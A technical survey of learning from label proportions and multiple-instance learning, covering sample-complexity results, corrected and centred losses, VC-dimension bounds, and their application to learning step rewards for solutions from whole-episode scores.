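# Learning about instances from labels on groups: label proportions, multiple-instance learning and step rewards from episode scores

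## Bags, instances and episodes: the learning problem

Some learning problems provide labels for groups of examples but not for the individual examples. For instance, a marker might label a ten-step mathematics solution "right" or "wrong" by comparing its final answer with the answer key. A teacher, or an engineer training a language model to solve such problems, would like a score for each step, so that a good step in a failed solution earns credit and a bad step does not. The question is what we can learn about single steps from thousands of these verdicts on whole solutions.

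Suppose that a solution is right exactly when none of its steps is wrong. Ten steps can be right or wrong in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. The verdict "right" leaves only one possible pattern, while "wrong" leaves the other 1,023. A marker who reported that three steps were wrong, without saying which, would leave 120. Learning more requires comparing solutions. A kind of step that appears often in wrong solutions and hardly ever in right ones is suspect.

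Two branches of machine learning study data of this form. In learning from label proportions (LLP), the only label information for each group is its share of positive examples. In multiple-instance learning (MIL), each group has a single label, usually yes or no.

### Terms and notation

An instance is a single example whose label nobody observes, such as one step of a solution. A bag is a group of instances that receives one label, such as the whole solution. The aggregation rule is the function that turns the hidden instance labels into the bag label. It may be a sum, mean, maximum or minimum.

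There are m bags, each of size k, so there are n = mk instances in total. For example, a thousand solutions of ten steps each give 10,000 instances but only 1,000 bag labels. Each instance has a description x, which the learner sees, and a hidden label y, either 0 or 1. The instance probability η(x) is the chance that an instance with description x is positive, and the base rate p is the share of positives among all instances.

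Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) use this notation for LLP in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*. The learner sees the description of every instance and the label proportion of each bag, α = (y₁ + … + yₖ)/k. The aim is to predict well on individual examples.

Classical MIL uses the any-positive rule, under which a bag is positive if and only if it contains a positive instance. "Positive" means whatever the learner is meant to detect. In the marked solution, we call a wrong step positive, so a single wrong step makes the whole solution positive, meaning wrong. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) extends the problem to other aggregation rules, including the average, provided that the learner is given the rule in advance.

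A proportion carries more information than a verdict. Suppose that one step in ten is wrong over a large collection of ten-step solutions, so that p = 0.1. The average of the bag proportions is then 0.1, wherever the wrong steps lie. The share of failed solutions does not settle p in the same way:

- if every solution contains exactly one wrong step, all of them fail;
- if the wrong steps fall independently, about 65% fail, since 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.35;
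- if all the wrong steps sit together in a tenth of the solutions, only 10% fail.

To infer p from failures, the learner has to know how errors cluster. A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of bags and bag labels determines it, so that a learner with unlimited data could recover it. Here p is identifiable from proportions, but identifying it from verdicts requires a further assumption.

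Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability. It can be counted in bags or instances, and the two counts differ by a factor of k. It also depends on whether the setting is realizable, meaning that the true predictor belongs to the class of models under consideration. Otherwise, the learner can at best find the closest model in the class.

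Training can compare predictions with bag labels at two levels. For a bag of ten instances with six positives, a bag-level loss compares the mean of the model's ten predictions with 0.6, while an instance-level loss compares each prediction with 0.6.

### Where the two problems came from

Multiple-instance learning began with drug design. A drug works by binding to a pocket in a much larger molecule, and whether it binds depends largely on the drug's shape. But the bonds inside a drug molecule rotate, so one molecule can take many shapes, and a laboratory test can show that it binds without identifying which shape was responsible.

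*Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) compares this to a locksmith who must work out what shape of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over their key chains without saying which key works, and the locksmith cannot try the door. The locksmith knows only that each chain holds a key that works. Inactive molecules help, because none of their shapes can bind. On the task of predicting whether a molecule smells of musk, algorithms that ignored the ambiguity did very poorly, and the best algorithm tried to identify the shapes responsible.

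One origin of LLP is the study of voters and consumers. In *Learning about individuals from group statistics*, which dates from 2005, Kück and de Freitas (2012) imagine knowing that 73% of the people in district A voted for the "purple" party, against 25% in district B and 85% in district C. Census records give the age, education and income of the people in each district, but not their votes. The task is to learn how a person's characteristics relate to their vote. Kück and de Freitas started from MIL and replaced each group's yes-or-no label with a fraction, which they treated as a noisy estimate to allow for problems such as miscounted votes.

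Interest in LLP revived with changes in online advertising. Advertisers want to predict from the details of a click whether the user will go on to buy something or sign up (a conversion), and the prediction is used in automated bids for advertising space. The click happens on a publisher's site and the conversion on the advertiser's, and third-party cookies used to make it easy to link the two. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, describe how browser makers, under pressure over privacy, introduced interfaces that release cross-site data only in aggregate. The learner then has a list of clicks and the number of conversions that followed, but can't tell which click led to which conversion. The clicks are the instances and kα is the conversion count.

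These systems keep changing. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) announced that Google would retire its Attribution Reporting interface in Chrome and Android, in part because few companies had adopted it. Apple's *Using AdAttributionKit to measure app ad performance* describes reports that carry less data when there are fewer conversions. *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a working draft from the web standards body W3C, proposes a browser interface that returns conversion counts by group, with random noise added. The groups might be based on the site where an advertisement ran or on the advertisement's content. An instance's features would then determine its bag, so the bags would not be random samples of clicks.

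### Episodes as bags

An episode is one complete sequence of steps by an agent or a model, and H is its number of steps. The ten-step solution is an episode with H = 10, and a game played to the end is also an episode. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, each step t has a step reward rₜ, and the return is the total reward of the episode, r₁ + … + r_H. When the learner observes only the return, the episode is a bag and the sum is its aggregation rule. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) made this correspondence explicit for MIL. Return decomposition means learning step rewards whose sum predicts the observed return.

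A verdict on a finished solution is an outcome label, which applies to the whole episode. The table compares the two kinds of episode with the two original problems.

| | Votes by district (LLP) | Drug binding (MIL) | Episode with a return | Solution with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | The voters of a district | A molecule | An episode | A solution |
| Instance | One voter | One shape of the molecule | A step | A step |
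| Hidden instance label | Voted purple or not | Binds or does not | Step reward | Right or wrong |
| Bag label | Share of purple votes | Active or inactive | Return | Right or wrong |
| Aggregation rule | Mean | Active if any shape binds | Sum | Right if no step is wrong |

The rule in the last column is an idealisation. For example, two errors in a calculation can cancel out, and a marker who checks only the final answer will then mark the solution as right even though two of its steps are wrong.

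In work on language models, an outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels to score complete solutions. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step or each prefix (the solution up to and including a given step). The term PRM covers both models trained on human labels for every step and models trained on labels from final answers alone, with the prefixes as instances.

### Three goals

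People use bag labels to predict the labels of new bags, to predict the labels of instances, or to choose good actions using the learned scores. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

In the drug problem, a chemist deciding which new molecules are worth synthesising needs predictions about bags, while one trying to design a better molecule needs to know what shape the pocket requires, which is a question about instances. Dietterich and colleagues had both uses in mind.

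The same errors can affect bag accuracy and instance accuracy differently. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Multiple Instance Learning*, using the any-positive rule. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the instances in every negative bag, it is right about 99% of those instances but wrong about every negative bag. In a positive bag, the bag label can be right even when instance labels are wrong. For example, a scorer that marks step three as the mistake instead of step seven gets the verdict right but two steps wrong. After reviewing earlier comparisons of algorithms, Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that the best classifier for bags is rarely the best for instances. A high score on held-out verdicts is therefore poor evidence that the step scores are accurate.

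A scorer used to choose actions doesn't need to recover each step's true reward, but its rare errors can do more harm than they would in instance prediction. Suppose a correct ten-step solution has a return of 1. One scorer gives 0.1 to each step, and another gives the whole 1 to the last step. They disagree about every step, but an agent that maximises the total will prefer the same solutions under both, although it may learn faster with one than with the other. However, a scorer that is accurate on 99% of the steps in the collected data may still mislead an agent, because the agent can find steps in the remaining 1% that score too highly and repeat them.

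### How episodes differ from textbook bags

The steps of an episode depend on one another, as when step six of a solution uses the number that step five produced. Much of the theory of LLP, including that of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, assumes that the instances in a bag are drawn independently. MIL theory has partly allowed for dependence. Sabato and Tishby let the instances in a bag depend on one another in any way, reasoning that a bag usually describes a complex object with internal structure. In an episode, whether step six is sound may also depend on what came before it. If it does, no function η(x) of the step alone can give the right answer, and the learner has to include the history in x.

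Taking the prefix as the instance does this, but each prefix contains all the shorter ones. If a prefix counts as wrong once it contains a wrong step, the labels along a solution can change at most once, from right to wrong. Ten prefixes then allow 11 patterns instead of 1,024, and the verdict "wrong" leaves ten, one for each possible position of the first error. The longest prefix is the complete solution, so the verdict is also its label, whereas in a textbook bag with several instances, no instance comes with its own label.

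The third difference is where the bags come from. The guarantees of both Busa-Fekete and colleagues and Sabato and Tishby assume one fixed distribution. An agent's episodes come from its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and the scores are usually learned in order to change that policy. Once the policy changes, the agent produces different episodes, which a guarantee about the old ones does not cover. Advertising probably has a milder version of this problem, since predicted conversions affect bids, and bids affect which advertisements people see and click.

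### Three views of what bag labels can teach

The first view is that aggregate labels are enough to learn about instances, given enough data. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for bags formed at random. The second is that bag labels support predictions only about bags. Sabato and Tishby limit their guarantees to bags and warn that a sample of labelled bags does not, in general, yield an accurate rule for instances. The third is that how instances are grouped into bags determines what can be learned from the labels. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* that the grouping is rarely random in many applications.

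## The view that aggregate labels suffice, given enough data

The case for this view is strongest when instances are assigned to bags at random. Suppose an advertising platform randomly divides its clicks into bags of ten and releases the number of conversions in each bag. With enough bags, a learner can predict conversions for single clicks as well as it could with a label on every click. It needs more data to do this, and recent theory gives a fairly exact account of how much more.

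### A corrected label for each instance

Take a bag of k instances and pick one of them, with description x. The number of positives in the bag, kα, is the label of this instance plus the labels of the k − 1 others. On average, the instance itself contributes η(x). The others are in the bag by chance, so x carries no information about them, and each contributes the base rate p on average. Therefore

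E[kα | x] = η(x) + (k − 1)p,

where the left-hand side is the average number of positives over all bags that contain an instance with description x. Subtracting (k − 1)p leaves η(x) on the right. On the left it leaves kα − (k − 1)p, which is the same as k(α − p) + p. The learner can compute this number for every bag, because the average of all the label proportions is a good estimate of p. The number is an unbiased stand-in for the hidden label. It is nearly always wrong for a particular instance, but its average over many bags is right.

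Suppose k = 10 and p = 0.3, and that five of the ten instances in a bag are positive, so α = 0.5. The corrected label is 10 × (0.5 − 0.3) + 0.3 = 2.3. All ten instances receive this value, although their true labels are 0 or 1. In a bag with no positives, all ten receive −2.7.

Corrected labels are noisier than individual ones. An individual label has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The corrected label is a sum of ten independent labels minus a constant, so its variance is 2.1, ten times as large. If a rare kind of instance is positive with probability 0.6, a learner with 1,000 individual labels for this kind could estimate that probability with a standard error of about 0.015. With corrected labels from 1,000 bags that each contain one such instance, the standard error is about 0.046, and the learner needs about nine times as many bags to reduce it to 0.015.

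Using the proportion α itself as the label is less noisy but gives the wrong answer. In the same example, an instance with η(x) = 0.9 sits in bags whose average proportion is 0.36, and one with η(x) = 0.1 sits in bags whose average is 0.28, so the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08. The correction restores the difference by multiplying by k, which also multiplies the noise.

*Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) turns this correction into a general training method, EasyLLP. For a given prediction, the loss on a yes-or-no label has two possible values, one for a positive label and one for a negative label. In the bag above, EasyLLP gives the first a weight of 2.3 and the second a weight of −1.3. The loss on one bag can therefore be negative, but its average over random bags equals the average loss on individually labelled instances. The method works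 with any model and any loss, whereas several earlier methods applied only to linear models or relied on strong assumptions about the data.

In one test, Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained a neural network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using bags of 32 images. Over 200 passes through the data, the loss they estimated from the bags closely followed the true loss on single images, though it varied more between runs.

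### How many instances the learner needs

The measure of success in the theory is the excess loss β, the average loss of the learned model minus that of the best model in the class. With individual labels, reaching a given β takes on the order of 1/β² instances in general, but can take only on the order of 1/β in the realizable setting. The bounds below omit constants, logarithms and the size of the model class.

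EasyLLP needs about k²/β² instances. One factor of k comes from the variance of the corrected label. The other comes from all the instances in a bag sharing one corrected label, so averaging over them does not cancel its noise. The abstract of the 2023 paper describes the increase as a factor of k, which is correct for the size of the error. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of instances, undoing a k-fold increase takes k² times as many.

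In *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained a bound of order k³/β for the square loss, (y − h(x))², where h(x) is the model's prediction. This bound is smaller than k²/β² when β is less than 1/k. But it applies only if some model in the class predicts every label perfectly with a plain yes or no, which rules out noisy labels. Advertising data would not meet this condition, since two people with the same recorded details may act differently.

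In 2025, Busa-Fekete and colleagues reduced the dependence on k to linear for the square loss, even with noisy labels. Their bounds are k/β² in general and k/β in the realizable setting. They also give an intermediate bound of order k(γ + β)/β², where γ is the mean squared difference between the best model in the class and the true η. This bound approaches k/β as γ approaches zero.

The improvement comes mainly from centring. In the bag with five positives instead of the expected three, EasyLLP raises all ten corrected labels by 2, whatever the instances look like. Much of this change doesn't help to show which model is better. Centring compares the bag's surplus of positives with the surplus the model predicts for it. Suppose the model's average prediction over all the data is 0.3 and its ten predictions for this bag add up to 4.4. The model predicts a surplus of 1.4, which is 0.6 below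 the actual surplus of 2. The loss for the bag is the square of this gap divided by k, or 0.036, plus the squared difference between the model's average prediction and p. The second term is zero here because p is also 0.3.

Over random bags, this loss has the same average as the square loss on single instances. Its variance stays roughly constant as bags grow, because the gap is typically of order √k and the loss divides its square by k.

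A few unusual bags could still have very large gaps. For the proof, Busa-Fekete and colleagues clip the loss by dropping the squared-gap term whenever the gap exceeds a threshold that grows slightly faster than √k. This prevents rare bags from dominating the average but introduces a small bias. For k = 10 and β = 0.01, the threshold is about 32 and the gap cannot exceed 20, so clipping only matters for larger bags. They left clipping out of their experiments because the method worked well without it and it would have added a setting to tune.

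The table gives the orders of growth. The last column puts k = 10 and β = 0.01 into the formula for instances. Because the bounds omit constants, these figures are useful for comparing the bounds but not for planning a data set.

| Result | Setting | Instances | Bags | Instances at k = 10, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2023 | Any bounded loss | k²/β² | k/β² | 1,000,000 |
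| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Square loss, realizable, no label noise | k³/β | k²/β | 100,000 |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2025 | Square loss | k/β² | 1/β² | 100,000 |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2025 | Square loss, realizable | k/β | 1/β | 1,000 |

These are counts of data, and they do not limit the computing time needed to find the best model.

### Why the number of bags need not grow

In the last two rows of the table, the formula for the number of bags no longer contains k. A learner with bags of 100 instances needs about as many labels as one with bags of 10.

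A small example from Busa-Fekete and colleagues shows why. The learner knows that one of two models is correct and has to find out which. If the models predict different numbers of positives overall, the learner can tell them apart by counting the positives in the whole data set, and the grouping makes no difference. The problem is hard when both models predict the same base rate.

Suppose half of all instances are type A and half are type B. Under the first model, type A is positive with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4. The second model reverses these probabilities. Both imply that half of all instances are positive, and the mean squared difference between them, which corresponds to β, is 0.04. A bag with equal numbers of A and B cannot distinguish the models, since both predict the same count. But random bags are seldom exactly balanced. A bag of 100 might contain 55 of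 type A and 45 of type B, so that the first model predicts 51 positives and the second 49. The count has a standard deviation of about 4.9, so one bag is weak evidence, and the learner adds up the evidence from many bags.

In a bag of 400, a typical imbalance is 210 to 190. The two predictions differ by 4, and the standard deviation of the count is about 9.8. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same as before because a larger bag has both a larger chance imbalance and a noisier count, and these effects cancel. Each bag provides evidence of order β regardless of its size, so the learner needs about 1/β bags.

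Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better on this problem when the bags are large. They bound the information that one bag label can carry about which model is correct, and derive a lower bound of order 1/β bags, or k/β instances. This matches the realizable upper bound apart from logarithms, and it holds for some problems but not necessarily for all. Li and colleagues had proved a similar lower bound with extra factors of log k.

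The effect of larger bags depends on whether labels or instances are scarce. If a firm pays for each bag label and has plenty of unlabelled instances, it needs no more labels for larger bags under these bounds. If it has a fixed stock of a million clicks, moving from bags of ten to bags of 100 reduces the number of labels from 100,000 to 10,000, which lowers accuracy. When a model writes solutions, longer solutions don't require more whole-solution labels under these assumptions, but the model has to generate more steps.

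The comparison also holds β fixed, which may be unreasonable when positives become rarer as bags grow. If solutions contain one wrong step on average, whatever their length, then p = 1/k, and a model that predicts 1/k for every step already has a square loss of just under 1/k. A useful step scorer has to do better, so β has to be well below 1/k. The guarantee then requires more than k bags, so the number of bags required grows with length.

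### What happened in experiments

Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the centred loss on four tasks: odd against even digits, animals against machines in small photographs, simulated particle collisions, and high against low incomes in census data. They shuffled each data set, divided it into bags of between 1 and 512 examples, and measured accuracy on single test examples. The centred loss had the highest accuracy at every bag size. Its lead was largest when bags were big and training was short.

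In a separate test of variance, they drew x uniformly between 0 and 1, made the label positive with probability x², and estimated the loss of a model that predicts x. The variance of the centred estimate stayed near 0.034 as the bag size k grew, then rose to 0.055 at k = 256. The variances of EasyLLP and of the method of Li and colleagues grew in proportion to k. The centred estimate's variance rose at k = 256 because the centred loss needs the model's average prediction, which they estimated from the other bags in a batch of 1,024 examples, and at that size there are only three other bags.

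The comparison with an older method, which creates artificial instance labels that match the proportions, is less direct because Busa-Fekete and colleagues took its results from the 2023 paper, which used similar networks. At k = 64, all the methods in the 2025 experiments had accuracy above 0.8 on the photographs and above 0.65 on the collisions, compared with about 0.65 and under 0.6 for the older method.

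These experiments support the theory under its own conditions, because the bags were formed at random. The reported accuracies are also slightly optimistic, because each comes from the learning rate with the best test accuracy for that method and bag size. Choosing that rate requires individual labels, which a learner with only label proportions would not have.

### Other losses and other kinds of label

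The square loss is convenient for proofs, but advertisers usually train conversion models with the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and has no upper limit. In September 2025, Applebaum and colleagues extended centring to nearly any loss. They rewrite the loss on a yes-or-no label as one term plus the label times a second term, f₂, where both terms depend only on the prediction. The estimate for a bag multiplies α − p, which is typically of order 1/√k, by the difference between the bag's total f₂ and its expected value, which is typically of order √k, so neither the product nor its variance grows with k.

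Because the log loss can be arbitrarily large, a few bags could dominate an ordinary average. Applebaum and colleagues therefore divide the bags into groups, average within each group and take the median of those averages. They compare every pair of models in this way and eliminate those that clearly lose. The learner needs about k/β² instances if the losses have finite second moments. In the realizable setting, it needs about k/β if the loss also rises fast enough as predictions move away from the truth. For the log loss, this second condition requires the model's predictions to stay away from 0 and 1.

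The results cover bags of different sizes, with the average size in place of k. They also cover labels that are counts, such as the number of purchases after each click, when only the bag's total is known. This is similar to learning step rewards from an episode's return, if the rewards are whole numbers. The guarantee is weaker for counts because the bound includes an extra factor of c², where c is the number of possible label values. It applies to the square loss and a loss for counts, but not to the usual multiclass loss.

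In their experiments, a simpler method called proportion matching had the lowest log loss on small bags. It compares the model's average prediction for a bag with the bag's label proportion and makes no correction. The new loss did better on large bags for every task except telling odd digits from even ones. The pattern was the same on a stream of advertising data, where the new loss did better throughout with bags of 2,048. On the other tasks, no method learned anything useful from bags that large.

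Applebaum and colleagues suggest that proportion matching does well on small bags because it can recover η when the setting is realizable, and that otherwise its bias grows with k. But in the earlier experiments, which used the square loss and measured accuracy, the centred loss beat proportion matching on small bags too. An unbiased loss therefore has a well-supported practical advantage on large bags, but on small bags the advantage depends on which loss and measure are used.

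### Predicting proportions is a different task

A similar guarantee seems to hold under very few conditions, according to an older result. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) showed in *On Learning from Label Proportions* that the number of bags needs to grow only with the logarithm of the bag size. The bags must be independent of one another, but the instances inside a bag may depend on each other in any way. For a fairly simple class of models (VC dimension 10, a standard measure of flexibility), an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 940,000 bags of size ten and 1.23 million bags of size 100, an increase of less than a third.

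However, this error only measures how well a model predicts the proportions of new bags. Predicting these proportions is easy when the bags are large and random. If p = 0.3 and k = 1,000, nearly every bag has a proportion between 0.27 and 0.33, so a model that predicts 0.3 for every instance will match them closely without distinguishing one instance from another.

Yu and colleagues add further assumptions to get from proportions to instances. One of their models picks each instance for a bag independently and with equal probability. If the predicted proportions are nearly always within ε of the truth, the share of misclassified instances in this model is at most of order ε²k, where k is the bag size. To keep that share fixed as bags grow, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/√k. Because the number of bags in their first result grows with 1/ε², the number needed then grows roughly in proportion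 to k rather than logarithmically.

They also give a case in which no amount of data helps. If every bag is exactly half positive, a model that gets every label wrong still predicts every proportion correctly. The two-model example above avoids this problem because random bags vary in both composition and counts, so the learner can check whether the two vary together.

Nearly pure bags are the other extreme. If at least 95% of a bag's instances share one label and the model's predicted proportion of that label is within 0.02 of the true proportion, the model must be right about at least 88% of the instances. This guarantee does not require random grouping, but few applications offer such pure bags.

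Random grouping is not always necessary in practice. Yu and colleagues used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, treating whole demographic groups as bags. With 15 bags formed by occupation, their classifier misclassified 18.2% of people, compared with 24.3% for a baseline that gave everyone the majority label of their group. With five bags formed by race, it misclassified 24.0%, hardly better than the baseline's 24.3%. They attribute the difference to the racial groups being similar in their other characteristics, which made most of those bags redundant.

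### Which assumptions episodes break

The guarantees for random bags assume that all instances are independent draws from one distribution and that no instance belongs to two bags. The corrected label depends on this at one step, where the other k − 1 instances each contribute p on average whatever x is. In an episode they usually don't. Let q(x) be the average rate of positives among the other instances in bags that contain x. The corrected label then averages

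η(x) + (k − 1)(q(x) − p).

Suppose a theorem tends to come up in hard problems. A step that cites it is wrong 30% of the time, the same as the base rate, but the other nine steps in those solutions are wrong 50% of the time. The corrected label for that step averages 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.1, so the learner will rate an average step as very bad. More data will only bring its estimate closer to this wrong value. Even a small dependence causes a large error in a long episode. With 100 steps, a difference of 0.01 between q(x) and p shifts the average by 0.99, almost the whole range of a probability.

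The learner also cannot make the groups random by shuffling the steps afterwards, because it knows the totals only for the original episodes. An advertising platform could assign clicks to groups at random before counting conversions, but steps are already grouped by the solution they belong to.

The requirement that bags don't overlap is easier to meet. Separately generated episodes satisfy it, but continuations of the same opening don't, because they share steps. Episodes can vary in length as long as the variation is unrelated to the labels. If a model writes longer solutions when it has difficulty, length is related to the labels, and the result for bags of different sizes no longer applies.

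Finally, the correction needs a count or a sum. A return is a sum, so an engineer could compute corrected step rewards from it, although dependence would still be a concern. A verdict of "wrong" doesn't give the number of wrong steps, so there is no α to put into the formula.

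## The view that a bag label supports predictions about bags only

Classical MIL theory deals directly with yes-or-no verdicts. Sabato and Tishby proved its main general result, which guarantees accurate predictions about new bags from a fairly small number of labelled ones while assuming very little about the data. They also give an example in which no such guarantee is possible for instances.

### A guarantee for new bags

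The result uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "positive if x is at least t", where x is a single number and t can vary, has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can label one example either way, but none can label a smaller number positive and a larger one negative, such as 3 positive and 5 negative. For a given error and confidence, the number of labelled examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

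With a fixed aggregation rule, every class of instance models produces a class of bag models. If the instance models have VC dimension d, Sabato and Tishby show that the bag models have a VC dimension of at most

max{16, 2d log₂(2ek)},

where e is about 2.718 and k is the largest bag size. This is linear in d and logarithmic in k. For d = 10, the limit is about 115 with bags of ten, 182 with bags of 100 and 248 with bags of 1,000.

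The bound holds for any known yes-or-no aggregation rule and does not require independent instances, so it covers solutions whose steps build on each other. It limits how much data is needed but not the computing time, which can be prohibitive even for simple classes.

Similar guarantees about bags exist for other kinds of bag label. In *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, Goel and Klivans (2017) gave efficient algorithms for predicting the labels of future bags when the label is a smooth, increasing function of the instance labels. If that function is an average, the amount of data their method needs does not depend on the bag size.

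### Counting the labellings

To prove the logarithmic bound, suppose the bag models can label s bags in all 2ˢ possible ways. These bags contain at most ks instances in total. Because the aggregation rule is fixed, two models that label the bags differently must also label at least one of these instances differently. The instance models must therefore be able to label these instances in at least 2ˢ different ways.

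However, a class with a small VC dimension has relatively few ways of labelling a large pool. A standard result called Sauer's lemma puts the number for N examples at no more than (eN/d)ᵈ. Setting N = ks gives

2ˢ ≤ (eks/d)ᵈ.

The left side doubles with each additional bag, while the right side grows only as a fixed power of s, so s can be at most roughly d log k.

For the threshold rules, we can count the labellings exactly, because a threshold can split N distinct numbers in N + 1 ways. Five bags of ten contain 50 instances, which allow 51 labellings, more than the 32 that five bags require. Six bags require 64, but their 60 instances allow only 61. The VC dimension of the bag models is therefore at most five. For bags of 100, the same count gives at most nine.

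Counting can overestimate the VC dimension. Under the any-positive rule, for example, a threshold t makes a bag positive exactly when the largest number in the bag is at least t. Only that number affects the bag's label, so the VC dimension stays at 1 for bags of any size.

For other classes the logarithm is unavoidable. Sabato and Tishby show this with a construction that can be illustrated by three bags of eight instances, arranged in a grid with one row for each bag. There are eight models, each with a different column and a different combination of rows. Each model labels the instances in its column and rows positive and all others negative. Three rows have 2³ = 8 combinations, so the eight models can label the three bags in every possible way. No two instances can receive all four combinations of labels, so the instance models have a VC dimension of only 1. The general version gives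 bag models with a VC dimension of at least d⌊log₂ k⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The same growth appears with halfspaces, a class that people use in practice. A halfspace rule labels an instance positive if a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold. In *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces*, Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) proved that with D features and the any-positive rule, the VC dimension for bags of k instances is at least ⌊D/2⌋(⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1). With 20 features and bags of 100, that is at least 70, compared with 21 for single instances. Sabato and Tishby independently found a similar bound.

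The logarithmic bound assumes that one model labels every instance in the bag. An earlier paper by Sabato and Tishby, *Homogeneous Multi-Instance Learning with Arbitrary Dependence*, considers the case where each position in the bag has its own rule. The VC dimension is then at least k(d − 2). For d = 10 and k = 100, that is at least 800, compared with at most 182 for a shared model. A scorer that learned separate rules for step one, step two and so on would therefore need far more solutions.

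### Why the guarantee stops at bags

Sabato and Tishby's guarantee limits the share of new bags that the model labels wrongly. Their counterexample shows why no such guarantee holds in general for single instances. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, the any-positive rule makes every bag positive. The bag labels would be the same if the two kinds of instance swapped roles, so a learner cannot tell from them which kind is positive.

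In the simplest case, each bag contains one positive and one negative instance. Three models then predict every bag label correctly: the true one, one that reverses every instance label, and one that calls every instance positive. Their error rates on instances are 0%, 100% and 50%. More bags of this kind would not help to choose between them, since all three models would predict those labels correctly too. Label proportions would rule out the all-positive model, which predicts a proportion of 1 when the true proportion is one half, but not the reversed model, as Yu and colleagues pointed out for bags that are exactly half positive.

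*Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) describes a problem that is harder to notice than a lack of negative bags. A learner has images labelled by whether they contain a spoon, and forks appear in exactly the same images as spoons. A fork detector then predicts the labels just as well as a spoon detector, even if there are thousands of negative images. Images of forks without spoons would show that the label does not refer to forks.

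This confusion does no harm to someone who only wants to label new images from the same source, because the fork detector will label those images correctly. It matters to someone who wants to locate the spoon, or to use the detector in a kitchen where people keep forks and spoons in separate drawers.

### When the instances are independent

Both counterexamples depend on instances that occur together. If all the instances in all the bags are independent draws from one distribution, and some of them are negative, then every kind of negative instance sometimes lands in a bag with no positives. Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, showed that learning from such bags reduces to learning from single instances with partly wrong labels. The reduction works as follows:

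1. Pick one instance at random from each bag, discard the others, and give the chosen instance the label of its bag.
2. The chosen instances are independent draws from the instance distribution, because each comes from a different bag.
3. A positive instance always makes its bag positive, so its label is right.
4. A negative instance gets the wrong label if at least one of the other k − 1 instances is positive. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the base rate, and it is the same for every negative instance.
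5. An algorithm that can cope with errors of this kind learns a classifier for instances. The any-positive rule then turns it into a classifier for bags.

Learning theorists call these errors one-sided random classification noise, because they affect only one of the two labels and occur at a constant rate. Blum and Kalai's result applies to every class of models that is learnable from data with such noise, including every class that is learnable when random noise affects both labels.

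Negative labels are never wrong, so a learner can cope with the noise by considering only models that agree with all of them. It then chooses the model among these that agrees with the most positive labels.

Earlier work had dealt with particular classes. Long and Tan (1998), in *PAC Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles with Respect to Product Distributions from Multiple-Instance Examples*, studied the rectangles that Dietterich and colleagues had used for drug molecules. These rectangles label an instance positive if each of its features lies within a certain range. Long and Tan assumed that the instances in a bag are independent of one another, and that the features of each instance are too. The bound on their algorithm's running time is polynomial, but it grows with the twelfth power of the bag size, so doubling the bag size multiplies the bound by about 4,000. It also grows with the twentieth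 power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error on new bags.

In *On Learning from Ambiguous Information*, Auer (1998) credits Long and Tan with the first positive theoretical result for rectangles under independence, which first appeared in 1996. Later work dropped the condition on features. Blum and Kalai then reduced the number of bags needed to the order of D²k/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the number of features.

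Auer's own algorithm illustrates how bag labels can reveal something about instances. If instances are independent, their base rate can be calculated from the bag labels. For example, if a solution is right only when every step is right, and 35% of ten-step solutions are right, then about 90% of steps must be right, because the tenth root of 0.35 is about 0.9.

Suppose that 12% of all steps are longer than 100 words, but only 5% of the steps in right solutions are. Every step in a right solution is itself right, and independence makes these steps a fair sample of all right steps. Long steps that are right therefore make up 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of all steps, which leaves 7.5% for long steps that are wrong. The learner can therefore work out, without a label on any step, that a long step is wrong with probability 7.5/12, or 62.5%.

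### How fast verdicts lose information

Correct solutions become rare as bags grow. If 10% of instances are positive, the probability that a negative instance is in a positive bag is 1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61 for bags of 10 instances. For bags of 50 it is 0.994, so only about six in 1,000 negative instances carry a negative label.

Doran and Ray bound the data needed to learn an instance classifier with error ε at order 1/(εγ), ignoring logarithms and the VC dimension. Here γ is a lower limit on the chance that a negative instance comes from a negative bag. If instances are independent, γ is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the proportion of positive instances and k is the bag size. With 10% positives, 1/γ is about 2.6 for bags of 10 and 175 for bags of 50. Simon proved in *PAC-Learning in the Presence of One-sided Classification Noise* that the underlying bound for one-sided noise is within a logarithmic factor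 of the best that any learning strategy can achieve.

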